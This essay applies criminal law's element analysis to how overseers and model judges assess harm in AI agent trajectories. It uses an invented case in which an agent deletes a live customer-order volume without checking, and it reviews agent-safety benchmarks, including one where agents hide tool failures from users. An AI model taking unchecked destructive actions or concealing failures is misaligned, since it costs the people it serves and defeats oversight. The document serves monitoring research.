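# Judging harm by tool-using AI agents element by element: act, circumstance, result, causation and mental state

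## How criminal law proves an offence element by element

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account. Each run leaves a record called a trajectory, which contains the agent's instructions, written reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' output, in order. Safety testers read trajectories to find out whether an agent did harm, and they often sort what they find under broad harm labels such as "lead to property loss" or "violate law or ethics". There are usually too many runs for people to read, so testers often give the trajectory and the label to a second language model, called a model judge, which gives a single yes-or-no answer.

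A yes-or-no answer to whether an agent "led to property loss" has to cover several questions at once. Suppose an agent cancels a hotel booking and the customer loses a deposit. The answer could depend on whether the cancellation went through, whether the deposit was refundable, whether the hotel would have kept the money anyway, and perhaps whether the agent had read the hotel's terms. Two judges might agree on all of these facts and still give opposite answers, because one thinks a loss the agent did not foresee should not count. They might also both answer yes for contradictory reasons. The overseer, meaning whoever has to act on the verdict, cannot tell from a yes alone how the judge answered each question or why.

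Criminal courts have a similar difficulty, because "criminal damage" is a short name for several facts. Lawyers split the offence into parts, called elements, and require proof of each one. An overseer can judge an AI system's actions the same way without assuming that the system can commit a crime or deserve punishment.

Much of the modern vocabulary comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for American states' criminal statutes. The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, approved the text in 1962 after a decade of drafting under the Columbia law professor Herbert Wechsler. Robinson and Dubber (2007), in *The American Model Penal Code*, report that thirty-four states enacted new codes under the Code's influence between 1962 and 1983, and that thousands of court opinions cite it.

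### Conduct, circumstance and result

Under the Code, the facts that make up an offence come in three kinds. Conduct is what the person did or failed to do. A circumstance is a fact that must hold when the person acts, and a result is a change that the conduct must cause. Child (2016), in *Teaching the elements of crimes*, illustrates them with the English offence of criminal damage. The conduct is throwing a stone, the result is a smashed window, and the circumstance is that the window does not belong to the thrower.

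Conduct must include a voluntary act or a failure to do something that the person was physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary acts. A failure to act is enough by itself only where there is a legal duty to act, such as the duty to file a tax return or a parent's duty to care for an infant. Thoughts alone are never enough. Their nearest counterpart in a trajectory would be a plan that an agent sets out in its reasoning and then drops. Such a plan is not yet conduct, though it may be good evidence of what the agent was aiming at.

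Circumstances often separate a crime from an ordinary act. A cleaner and an intruder may walk through the same office door at night, and the only difference is that the cleaner has permission. The same is true of much of what agents do. A command that deletes a folder looks identical in the log whether or not the agent had authority to delete it.

Some offences lack one of the three kinds of element. Trespass has no result element, since the trespasser need not break or take anything. Other offences add a mental requirement that need not correspond to any outward fact. Burglary requires entering a building with the purpose of committing a crime inside, but the offence is complete even if the burglar never commits that crime.

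The three kinds of element are not always easy to tell apart. Simons points out in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* that the drafters never explained how to distinguish them, even though the Code's definitions of purpose and knowledge depend on the difference. He discusses, for example, a law against insulting someone in a way likely to provoke violence. A court could treat the insult as the conduct, or it could treat speaking as the conduct and the insulting character of the words as a circumstance. The second, narrower reading of conduct is probably more useful for agent records, because anyone can check the bare tool call in the log, while its meaning usually depends on facts outside the log.

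### The mental states

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* defines four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The definitions of purpose and knowledge vary slightly depending on the kind of element.

A person acts purposely towards a result when causing it is his conscious object, and purposely towards his own conduct when his conscious object is to act in that way. He acts purposely towards a circumstance if he is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists. This last definition has to be looser because nobody can aim at a fact that is already settled. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report No. 2* (2017), a draft for a new criminal code in the District of Columbia, gives the example of someone who fires a loaded gun with the goal of killing the victim. A further motive makes no difference, so a killer who wants the death only as a way to an inheritance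 still causes it purposely.

Knowledge does not require wanting anything. A person acts knowingly towards his conduct or a circumstance when he is aware that his conduct is of that kind or that the circumstance exists. Towards a result, he must be aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. The Commission's example is a campaigner against child labour who blows up a factory, practically certain that the night guard will die and wishing that he would not. The campaigner kills the guard knowingly but not purposely. (The Code also has a rule for people who strongly suspect a fact and avoid confirming it, known as wilful blindness.)

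A defendant is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a circumstance exists or that a result will follow. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given what the defendant was trying to do and what he knew. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a life consciously takes a substantial risk, but he is not reckless because the risk is justifiable.

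A person is negligent when he fails to notice a risk he should have noticed, and that failure is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take in his situation. The risk can be the same as in recklessness. A driver who keeps up his speed on an icy road may be reckless if he sees the ice, or negligent if he never notices it but any careful driver would have.

These definitions require different kinds of evidence. Simons writes that purpose and knowledge concern only the individual's state of mind, negligence concerns almost only an external standard of care, and recklessness combines the two. Negligence therefore requires the least evidence of what happened inside the actor, which makes it quite appealing when the actor is a language model.

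Strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, requires no mental state. The drafters distrusted it and confined it mainly to "violations", minor offences punishable by no more than a fine. They reasoned that a violation does not condemn the offender as a criminal conviction does.

Three more rules in section 2.02 govern how the mental states fit into an offence:

- Proof of a more serious mental state satisfies a requirement for a lesser one. Someone who breaks a window on purpose cannot escape a charge of reckless damage by saying that he was not reckless.
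- Where the law names no mental state for an element, recklessness is the minimum.
- Where the law names one mental state without saying which elements it covers, it covers all the material ones, unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise. "Material" here leaves out technical matters such as which court has jurisdiction.

### A property offence taken apart

The Code's offence of criminal mischief shows how the elements combine. In its basic form, a person commits it by purposely or recklessly damaging another person's tangible property. Negligence is enough only if he uses fire, explosives or something similarly dangerous. The table applies the basic form to a man who throws a stone at a window.

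| Element | Kind | In the example | Mental state that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voluntary act | Conduct | He throws the stone | Recklessness, though a voluntary throw nearly always settles the point |
| Damage | Result | The window breaks because of the throw | Recklessness: he is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will break, and throws anyway |
| The thing is tangible property | Circumstance | The window is a physical object | Recklessness, hardly ever in dispute |
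| The property is another's | Circumstance | Someone else owns the window | Recklessness: he is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is someone else's, and throws anyway |

The statute lists the mental states only once, and the last column applies them to every element. Knowledge would also suffice, although the statute doesn't list it, because it ranks above recklessness. In the first row, the mental state adds very little. Simons suggests dropping mental states towards conduct, because the requirement of a voluntary act normally serves the same purpose. A man thrown into a building has not acted voluntarily, so there is no need to ask whether he "knowingly" entered it.

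The word "tangible" is a deliberate limit. According to the explanatory note in the American Law Institute's edition, a broader idea of property would have made business competition and breach of contract crimes. A purely financial loss counts as criminal mischief only if the person causes it by deception or threat. A shopkeeper who ruins a rival by charging lower prices, perhaps on purpose, commits no offence. A "property loss" harm label has no such limit unless someone adds one.

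The mental state also affects how serious the offence is. Purposely causing a loss of more than $5,000 is a felony, and purposely causing one of more than $100 is a misdemeanour. A person who causes financial loss only recklessly commits at most a petty misdemeanour, however large the loss. States may copy or alter these rules. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Criminal mischief* statute repeats the basic definition almost word for word, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely", and adds a separate paragraph on graffiti.

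### One mental state for the crime, or one for each element

Before the Code, lawyers commonly attached a single mental state to a whole crime, and spoke of intentional or negligent offences. This approach is called offence analysis, though some writers, including Child, use the term slightly differently, for the division of a crime into an outward part (*actus reus*) and a mental part (*mens rea*). Courts also sorted most crimes into those of "general intent" and those of "specific intent". *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) recounts that critics have long found these two terms vague and confusing. The Code replaced offence analysis with element analysis, in which each element has its own mental state.

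A Massachusetts murder trial that Simons describes illustrates the trouble with the older terms. The prosecution accused a nanny of shaking a baby to death, and the jury had to decide whether she had acted with "malice". The judge told them to consider whether a reasonable person, knowing what she knew, would have known that her intentional act created a substantial risk of death. What a reasonable person would have known is a question of negligence, though the words "intentional" and "known" make the test sound demanding. Simons observes that, read literally, the instruction would allow a murder conviction for a new driver who deliberately changes lanes on a busy road, forgets to check the blind spot and kills someone.

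Property offences show the difference more simply. In this example, a man clearing out a shared basement saws up a bicycle to get rid of it. He damages the bicycle on purpose in every version of the example, and only what he thinks about the owner changes.

If he knows that the bicycle is his neighbour's, he is guilty of criminal mischief. If he suspects that it may well be the neighbour's and saws anyway, with no good reason to run the risk, he is also guilty, because recklessness about ownership is enough. If he mistakes it for his own old bicycle and never thinks to check the name tag on the frame, he is at most negligent in the Code's sense and has not committed the offence. He may well still owe his neighbour a new bicycle under civil law.

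Offence analysis has no good way to separate these cases, because "intentional damage" can be read in two ways. The man meant to saw up the bicycle every time, so one court could convict him every time. Another could acquit him in the last case, on the ground that he never intended to damage *someone else's* property. If an agent meant to delete files but was wrong about whose they were, a model judge faces the same ambiguity in deciding whether the agent "intentionally destroyed user data".

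Element analysis also handles mistakes without a special doctrine. A mistake is a defence if and only if it rules out the mental state that some element requires. The man with the name tag made a foolish mistake, but even a foolish mistake can show that he was unaware of any risk. The result would be the same if his mistake were about property law, for example if he wrongly believed that the bicycle became his when the neighbour left it in the basement for a year. Not knowing that it is a crime to destroy other people's property would not help him. Simons thinks the drafters left the border between these two kinds of legal mistake badly in need of clarification, and an agent's misreading of an access policy could fall on either side.

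The mental state proved for each element can also affect the grade of the offence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, when the grade depends on the mental state, the lowest mental state proved for any material element determines it. If the man sawed up a $6,000 bicycle on purpose but was only reckless about who owned it, the offence would be graded as reckless, and he would face a petty misdemeanour instead of a felony.

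### Proving the elements separately

Under Section 1.12 of the Code, a court may convict only if the prosecution proves every element beyond a reasonable doubt, so an overall impression of guilt is not enough. Without that proof, the court assumes that the defendant is innocent. The New Jersey Courts' *Criminal Mischief* (2005), an instruction for judges to give to jurors, applies this rule. Jurors must find that the defendant damaged tangible property and, separately, that the property belonged to another person. The offence also requires purpose or knowledge, so a New Jersey jury would have to acquit a defendant who was only reckless, even if a jury applying the Code could convict on the same outward facts.

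The charge therefore fails if any element is not proved, however strong the evidence on the others. Overwhelming proof that the man destroyed the bicycle does not show that it belonged to his neighbour. A conviction for a lesser offence may still be possible if the prosecution proved all of its elements. Treating each element separately also makes it clear why a charge failed, so an appeal court or a new investigation can go straight to that point.

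The mental state must also exist at the right time, a requirement lawyers call concurrence or coincidence. Child argues that teachers should say more precisely that the mental state must coincide with the conduct, not with the whole outward part of the crime. The result may come much later, so someone who posts poisoned chocolates on Monday and sincerely regrets it on Wednesday has still committed murder if the victim eats them on Friday and dies. The man in the basement does not become guilty by learning the next day that the bicycle was his neighbour's and feeling pleased about it. If he had once planned to wreck the bicycle and later backs his car over it without seeing it, his old plan does not make the accident a crime.

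Trajectories are well suited to testing this requirement because they record the order of events. If a tool returned the message "this account belongs to another user" at step 14 and the agent changed the account at step 12, the message cannot show what the agent knew when it acted. A judge that reads the whole trajectory and then gives one overall answer can easily miss this difference in timing.

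Other legal systems divide crimes differently. Chinese courts mostly use a four-element theory, which *JUREX-4E* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with the crime of affray, or group brawling. The "subject" is the person who can commit the crime, here an organiser or active participant who has reached the age of criminal responsibility. The "object" is the interest the law protects, here public order. The "objective aspect" covers both the brawl and the injuries, and the "subjective aspect" is the intent. Lawyers in Germany and Japan commonly go through three stages in a fixed order. They ask whether the act fits the statutory description, then whether it was unlawful (self-defence would make it lawful), and then whether the person was to blame for it. A three-tier theory also has supporters in China, who disagree with the four-element school mainly over whether the parts should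 have an order.

The division into conduct, circumstance and result is a choice. It suits agent records because it separates the act, which the log shows, from the surrounding facts and the loss that followed, which the log may not show. Whichever division an overseer picks, writing the elements out is safer than trusting a model judge to supply them. Liu and colleagues had a language model draft four-element descriptions of six complicated Chinese crimes, with the statutes and the definitions of the four elements in its prompt. Legal experts gave the drafts an average of 3.96 out of 5, against 4.60 for descriptions by human specialists. The drafts were fairly accurate but tended to leave things out.

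## Turning "caused property loss" and "violated laws" into elements

An overseer must write the elements before checking them, and the harm labels in existing safety tests are a poor starting point. *AGENT-SAFETYBENCH* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 2,000 cases, most in simulated settings such as email accounts and databases. Each case has one of eight risk labels. "Lead to property loss" covers behaviour that "results in the loss or compromise of property in a broad sense", including money, intellectual property and important data. "Violate law / ethics" covers breaches of legal or ethical standards, such as helping to transport contraband.

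In *R-Judge*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) collected 569 records of agent runs to test whether language models can spot unsafe behaviour in them. Their labels are narrower, with separate ones for financial loss, property damage and data loss, and for "Illegal Activities" and "Ethics & Morality". But they write that risk types are "hard to define accurately", so they give an example of each instead of a definition.

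### Questions the labels leave open

Neither set of labels specifies whose property counts. In Zhang and colleagues' example of property loss, a user receives an email about a sick friend who needs money, and the agent sends the friend 10,000 yuan at the user's request. The money belonged to the user, who chose to send it, though perhaps because of a trick. In Yuan and colleagues' example of property damage, an agent cancels all the help on its way to fires at a convention centre. The people whose property is at risk there may have no connection with the agent or its user.

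It is also unclear whether harm must actually occur. The definition of property loss requires a result, but in explaining the money transfer, Zhang and colleagues say only that the email may have been a phishing attempt, so the friend may really have been ill. Yuan and colleagues' example of data loss is even weaker, because the agent only lists files that the user could delete, including a system configuration file. They call their standard "outcome as criterion", but several of their examples describe outcomes that might happen later.

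It is also unclear whether "loss" includes a deleted file that someone restores from a backup in ten minutes, or the wages of the person who restores it. "Compromise" is even broader and might cover a confidential design that a stranger has read but not altered, although Agent-SafetyBench has a separate label for leaks of sensitive data.

To apply the legal label, someone has to decide whose law applies. Zhang and colleagues fault one agent for recommending a night job as a porter to a 14-year-old because 14-year-olds cannot work as staff, but they do not name a country, and minimum working ages differ. Yuan and colleagues' example of an illegal activity is an agent that posts material from a web page without naming the source, which they treat as a breach of copyright. Most copyright disputes are civil, so a judge who takes "illegal" to mean "criminal" could reasonably answer no. The label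 "Violate law / ethics" covers both standards, so a yes does not establish that the agent broke a law.

Agent-SafetyBench labels each test case when it is written, according to the risk the case is most likely to provoke. After the run, a scoring model writes an analysis of the agent's behaviour and marks it safe or unsafe, but the published safety scores count only the safe marks. Averaged over 16 agents, the scorer marked 37.7% of runs on property-loss cases as safe. The other 62.3% did not necessarily cause property loss. Some of those agents may have taken a risk that caused no loss, and others may have been unsafe in a different way.

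### The deletion case

An invented example, the deletion case, shows how to be more precise. A company tells an AI agent to clear old files from a staging server, a machine where staff try out changes before customers see them. The agent finds a storage volume named "orders-old", reasons that it is "probably unused", and deletes it without checking. The volume held the only copy of live customer orders. An engineer had switched off the backup two weeks earlier. Rebuilding the orders costs the company $40,000.

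A good way to begin drafting is to separate the elements within the verb. In a 2016 draft, the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission notes that the verb in an offence usually combines conduct with either a result or a circumstance. In its example, "knowingly destroying property of another without consent", "destroying" combines an act, such as swinging a baseball bat, with a result, the destruction. "Property of another" and "without consent" are circumstances. "Using" a motor vehicle combines an act, such as pressing the accelerator, with the circumstance that pressing it amounts to using the vehicle.

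"Deleting", like "destroying", combines an act and a result. The agent sends a command, and the data disappears. A trajectory may show the command without showing that the data disappeared, because the server might have rejected the command or kept a recoverable copy.

"Property of another" needs more adjustment. An AI agent owns nothing, so this element would be true in every run. Permission separates a useful deletion from a harmful one, and it is closer to the Commission's "without consent". The table therefore has a row for permission instead of ownership. It uses recklessness as the required mental state because that is the *Model Penal Code*'s minimum when a law doesn't specify one.

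| Element | Kind | Mental state required | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a command to delete "orders-old" | Conduct | None beyond sending the command | The tool call in the trajectory; the server's own log |
| The volume held data that was still in use | Circumstance | Recklessness | Logs of which programs were using the volume; the engineers' accounts |
| The agent had no permission to delete that volume | Circumstance | Recklessness | The exact instruction; the access policy; what the person giving the instruction meant by "old files" |
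| The company lost the orders and had to pay to rebuild them | Result | Recklessness | A failed attempt at recovery; a search for other copies; the invoices and staff hours behind the $40,000 |
| The deletion caused the loss | Link between conduct and result | None of its own | The date of the backup change; whether the orders would have survived if the agent had left the volume alone |

The evidence for all three mentions of recklessness is what the agent had read and written before it sent the command. That evidence may be stronger for one row than for another. For example, "probably unused" suggests that the agent saw some chance that the volume was in use, but not that it doubted its permission or thought about backups.

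Some of the facts don't get their own row. The missing backup helps explain why the loss was permanent, so it belongs with the evidence for the result and for causation. The agent's failure to check is mainly evidence about its mental state, and giving it a separate row as well would count the same fact twice.

Overseers with other decisions to make should draft the table differently. A company deciding whether to refund its customers may not care what the agent was thinking, and could delete the third column. A developer deciding whether to withdraw the model might keep the rows but require purpose or knowledge. Whatever they choose, they should decide before reading the run, because anyone who already knows about the $40,000 will be tempted to pick a standard the agent fails.

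### Choosing a law

"Violated laws" cannot be given an element table until someone chooses a specific law. The deletion might breach the company's contracts with its customers, data-protection rules if the orders included names and addresses, or a criminal statute. Each has different elements, so an answer under one does not settle the others.

The computer-damage provision, section 1030(a)(5) of Title 18 of the US Code, is an obvious candidate among American criminal statutes. The official text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, contains three offences.

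| Paragraph | What the person must do | Mental state towards the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and as a result damage a protected computer without authorisation | Intention |
| (B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation, and as a result cause damage | Recklessness |
| (C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation, and as a result cause damage and loss | None stated |

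Paragraph (C) requires intentional access but specifies no mental state for the damage. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that omission would mean recklessness is required. However, Congress never adopted the Code, and paragraph (B) already covers reckless damage, so adding recklessness to (C) would make it almost entirely redundant.

The Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer (18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(B))*, a model jury instruction, divides paragraph (B) into three elements. The government must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, that he recklessly impaired the integrity or availability of data or a system as a result, and that the computer was of a kind the statute protects. "Damage" here means that impairment and does not require a financial loss of any particular amount.

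Suppose a human contractor had done exactly what the agent did. The company had asked the contractor to work on the server, so the access was authorised. A charge under paragraph (B) would therefore fail on its first element, unauthorised access, even though deleting a volume without checking seems reckless. A charge under paragraph (C) would fail for the same reason.

Paragraph (A) has no such requirement. Its words "without authorization" describe the damage, so someone who is allowed to use the server can still commit the offence. Hall Approved's *United States v. Michael Thomas* recounts how Thomas, upset that his employer, ClickMotive, had fired a colleague, spent a weekend deleting over 600 files and disabling backups. Repairs cost ClickMotive more than $130,000. A jury convicted Thomas under paragraph (A), and he appealed over the meaning of "without authorization". The Fifth Circuit,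 a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in 2017. Thomas had permission to use the system and to delete files as part of his job, but not to do that damage.

The contractor therefore cannot rely on having been allowed onto the server. But unlike Thomas, who wanted to harm the company, the contractor meant to remove a volume that he thought nobody needed. Whether he "intentionally" caused damage depends on whether the law requires him to have intended only the deletion or also the loss of useful data. The same ambiguity arose for the man who sawed up his neighbour's bicycle. If the contractor must also have intended the loss, he has committed none of the three offences, even though the company is $40,000 worse off.

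Conversely, an intruder who alters one record, which its owner corrects a minute later, may well have violated paragraph (A) without causing a loss that anyone would bother to report. An overseer who treats "caused property loss" and "violated laws" as roughly equivalent will misjudge both kinds of case.

Some recent AI laws make a comparison like the one with the contractor. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish their approach to "catastrophic risk". This includes the risk that a model acting without meaningful human oversight does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The incident must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's legislature used broader wording when it passed the RAISE Act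 in June 2025, covering any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to be more like California's.

These comparisons work well for outward facts. A transfer of money out of someone's account looks much the same whether a person or a model makes it. They are less helpful with mental states. Theft requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property, so someone still has to infer the imagined human's intention from the model's behaviour alone. The loss in the deletion case is far too small for either law to apply. The deletion also isn't theft, because the agent took nothing for itself or anyone else.

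### Where the kinds of element blur

Sorting facts into conduct, circumstances and results is harder than the finished table makes it look. Simons complains that the *Model Penal Code* never explains how to do it, and the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission says the same is true of every modern American code. The legal scholars Paul Robinson and Jane Grall called this a "major defect" in 1983. Many codes define conduct narrowly, as an act or omission, but elsewhere refer to the "nature" of the conduct, which seems to include much more. In an "unlawful killing of another human being", the nature of the conduct could be that it is unlawful, that it tends to kill, that it tends to kill a human being, or some combination of these.

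The deletion case has the same problem, because there are three ways to divide the same events into elements. "The agent deleted live customer orders" could describe conduct alone. It could also describe conduct (deleting a volume) and a circumstance (the volume held live orders). Or it could describe conduct (sending a command) and a result (the destruction of live orders).

Whether an element is classed as a result or a circumstance can still change the verdict, particularly for attempts. The Commission notes that modern codes generally require a higher mental state towards results when the charge is an attempt. Recklessness about the result may be enough for the completed offence, but an attempt requires at least knowledge. The mental state required for circumstances generally stays the same.

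Suppose the server had refused the delete command and the overseer counts attempts. If "the data was in use" is a circumstance, an agent that aimed to delete the volume and was reckless about its contents has made a culpable attempt. If "the destruction of live orders" is the result, the agent must have aimed to destroy live orders or been practically certain that it would, and "probably unused" is evidence against both. Two overseers could therefore agree on everything in the trajectory and still reach opposite findings, because one worded the data's being in use as a circumstance and the other as part of the result.

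The Commission's solution is to define conduct narrowly. An act is only a bodily movement, and everything else about it is a circumstance or a result, so every offence has a conduct element and at least one other element. For agents, the equivalent of a bodily movement is a tool call. "Deleted", "leaked" and "overpaid" never appear in a conduct row, because each includes something that the call alone does not establish.

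For an omission, the Commission's draft requires the usual legal duty to act and also that the person knew of the duty or was culpably unaware of it. "The agent failed to check the volume" can therefore be a conduct element only if a rule required the agent to check. The deletion case as it stands includes no such rule, so the missing check remains evidence about the agent's state of mind.

### Rules of conduct and rules of blame

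Whether the company should have had such a rule is a question about conduct in general, and it is easily confused with whether this agent deserves blame. Robinson's *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* argues that American criminal codes make this mistake in offences of creating a risk. A code should define which risks are forbidden and set out when someone who took one is blameworthy enough to convict. Codes that follow the *Model Penal Code* typically do only the second, through their definitions of recklessness and negligence.

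A harm label that relies on recklessness has the same gap. "Do not disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk" would be hard for an agent to follow because it does not identify which deletions are too risky. A rule of conduct would be more like "before deleting a volume, list its contents and confirm that a current backup exists". An agent can follow that, and an overseer can usually tell from the trajectory whether it did. If the agent's instructions had included this rule, the agent would have broken it even if "orders-old" had turned out to be empty.

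Blame would then be a separate matter. The agent might have ignored the rule, the instructions might have been too long for the rule to have much effect, or an earlier tool output might have wrongly shown the volume as empty. The breach is the same in each case, but the company would want to respond to each differently.

Yuan and colleagues describe a rule of this kind in their notes on how they built R-Judge. They mark a run as unsafe if the agent takes a risky action without first seeking confirmation, even if the user asked for that action. This rule of conduct is usable, but someone who saw only the label "Data Loss" would not know that it was being applied.

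Under such rules, an agent clearing out four hundred temporary volumes would have to check every one, and its owner might prefer the occasional accident. Overseers may also invent a rule after the loss, since nearly everyone will agree, once the orders are gone, that the agent should have looked inside the volume. An overseer who finds that no rule existed at the time should record this, judge the agent by its mental state alone, and then perhaps write the rule for next time.

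### Divisions that testers already use

Some recent projects divide an unsafe run into parts instead of giving it a single label, though none divides it quite as criminal law would. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built *ATBench*, a set of 1,000 synthetic trajectories for testing models that judge agents. For each of the 497 unsafe trajectories, they record where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. They give each of these three axes exactly one label, the one most central to the chain of events.

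Labelling harm and failure separately is an improvement, because the benchmark can then show when a judge is right about the harm but wrong about the failure. The harm axis is close to a result element, but it covers any consequence that was "realized or clearly intended". A label of financial harm could therefore mean that somebody lost money or that the agent was clearly trying to make them lose it. In criminal law, the loss would be a result and the aim would be a mental state (purpose), so an overseer reusing these labels would have to separate the two.

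The failure axis is also difficult to apply. When three people labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories, they matched the benchmark's labels 84.7% of the time for both the source of the risk and the harm, but only 67.3% of the time for the failure. Li and colleagues attribute this to categories with similar meanings. The deletion case suggests one reason for the overlap. It fits both "Unconfirmed or Over-privileged Action", which describes what the agent did, and "Flawed Planning or Reasoning", which describes the thinking that led to it. Annotators can choose only one label, so they have to leave out either the action or the reasoning.

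Models did much worse than people. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had an F1 score of 76.7% for telling safe runs from unsafe ones, but identified the right failure in only 13.5% of unsafe runs. A small model trained for this kind of diagnosis did best at identifying failures, at 16.5%. Newer models may well score higher, but if a third of the human labels disagree with the benchmark's, better models can solve only part of the problem, and the rest requires better drafting.

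*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the failure axis in two. The paper trains a monitor to decide before each step whether the agent may go ahead, using labels that separate the "failure", the safeguard the agent broke, from the "fault", the error that led to it. In the deletion case, the failure might be that the agent exceeded its authority, and the fault might be that it skipped a check or drew a bad inference from the volume's name. This distinction is fairly close to Robinson's, since the failure identifies a broken rule and the fault begins to explain why the agent broke it.

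The same fault can occur with different mental states, however. "Verification" is the right fault label whether an agent never thought of a check or saw the danger and went ahead without one. Gu and colleagues also instruct the labelling model not to choose a fault merely because information is missing. The same caution would help with mental states, because an agent whose reasoning doesn't mention a risk did not necessarily notice the risk and ignore it.

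Whether a failed attempt should count as harm depends on the purpose of the definition. When the labelling model marks the step at which harm occurs, it counts an attempt at an irreversible operation even if the environment later reports that the operation failed. That is sensible for this monitor, which has to act before a command runs, when nobody can know whether the command will succeed. The same rule would be wrong for a finding that an agent "led to property loss", because a refused delete command would count as harm even though every order was still there.

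*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) has the wording that sounds closest to criminal law. It searches for ordinary-looking settings that would lead a personal assistant agent to take harmful actions without anyone asking for them. Its instructions to the model judge include the heading "Judge Intent and Outcome Separately", followed by questions about whether the agent followed safe patterns of decision-making and whether its actions produced or risked harm. The first question is about the quality of the process rather than intent, since an agent can be sloppy without wanting to cause harm, or careful in doing damage it wants to do.

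The judge then combines both answers in a single safety rating from 1 to 5, and separately marks as true or false whether the agent carried out the harmful action. Nöther and colleagues found that the true-or-false answer was not enough by itself, because it also picked up runs in which the user had expressly authorised the action. They therefore count a run only if the action happened and the rating is 3 or lower. In effect, the rating covers process, outcome and lack of permission, a circumstance that has no row of its own. A separate row for permission would show whether its absence was the problem, which is unclear from a rating of 2 alone.

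That row would also show where the projects disagree. Nöther and colleagues tell their judge to treat the user's first message as authorisation for whatever the task reasonably requires, but to expect the agent to seek confirmation in some cases, such as when an action is irreversible and the task did not clearly imply it. Yuan and colleagues expect confirmation even for risky actions that the user specified. If the company had written "delete orders-old", the agent could have gone ahead without asking under the first approach but not under the second. An instruction to clear "old files" is vaguer, and both would probably require the agent to ask before deleting a whole volume. The overseer should write the chosen approach into the permission row so that every judge applies the same one.

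## Checking the act, the circumstances and the loss

The act, its circumstances and its result are outward facts, so an overseer can often look them up instead of inferring them. A server log shows whether a command ran, and a bank statement shows whether money left an account. Dividing a harm label into narrow questions works best for facts like these.

### One small question at a time

In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which the model judge answers only small factual questions about a run, and a separate program combines the answers. They argue that a model asked for a single overall verdict tends to overlook some constraints, get sums wrong or accept a deceptive agent's explanations.

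Their introductory example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. The user has a budget of $800 and wants the hotel to start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. FormalJudge checks the booking in four steps:

1. A model breaks the request down into facts to look up, such as the total cost, the arrival date and the check-in date.
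2. The system reads what it can directly from the tools' output, such as prices and dates. For anything else, it asks a model one question at a time and shows it only the relevant part of the trajectory.
3. A model writes the rule as a program in Dafny, a language designed for proving that code meets its specification. Here, the total must not exceed the budget, and if the agent booked a flight, the hotel must not start before the flight arrives.
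4. Z3, a program that solves logical problems, works out whether the facts satisfy the rule. The total of $750 is within budget, but the hotel starts a day too early, so the verdict is "unsafe".

Each fact should be binary (the answer is yes or no), grounded (evidence in the trajectory shows it directly) and answerable by the model from a small part of the run. The prices and dates in the Paris example aren't strictly binary, but the comparisons between them are. "Did the agent send a delete command?" meets all three criteria. "Was the agent careless?" also has a yes-or-no answer, but no single line of a trajectory shows carelessness, and a judge would have to read most of the run to form a view.

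The solver applies even a badly drafted rule. In one property-loss case in Agent-SafetyBench, a user asks an agent to claim a $1,000 prize announced in an email. Under FormalJudge's rule for such cases, a run is unsafe if the agent clicked a link and either the link looked suspicious or the sender was unknown. This rule includes an act and a circumstance but no result. An agent can break it without anyone losing anything, so proving that the agent broke it does not prove that the agent "led to property loss".

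Zhou and colleagues tested the method on runs by seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table shows how often each method gave the right verdict, averaged over the seven agents.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Plain model judge | Model judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Keeping to a user's constraints when ordering food or booking travel | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
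| Deceivers | Hiding a failure from the user | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Much of the ground truth came from other models, so a "right" answer is often one that agrees with them. The main text describes a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each of which judged every run three times, but the appendices give a different account for each benchmark. For VitaBench, Claude Opus 4.5 alone supplied the labels, so the score measures how well one use of that model agrees with another. For Agent-SafetyBench, the labels came from the benchmark's own annotations, with a vote among three models in ambiguous cases. Errors that the models share will not show up in these scores.

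The Deceivers labels depend on how Zhou and colleagues set up each run. They broke the agent's tools and expected to count the run as deceptive if the agent gave a substantial answer without mentioning the problem. One of FormalJudge's rules for deception is almost the same. The high score therefore mainly shows that the method can apply a rule already agreed on. That is still useful to an overseer who has drafted an element table, because the rule is then settled and only needs to be applied.

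It is less clear that the overseer needs a solver. The judge that wrote Python checks worked from the whole record instead of facts extracted one by one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of Dafny from the effect of the small questions. If a harm finding only requires every row of a table to be true, a spreadsheet could work it out. Zhou and colleagues also report that most of the remaining errors came from the models that split up the request and extracted the facts, and no solver can correct those errors.

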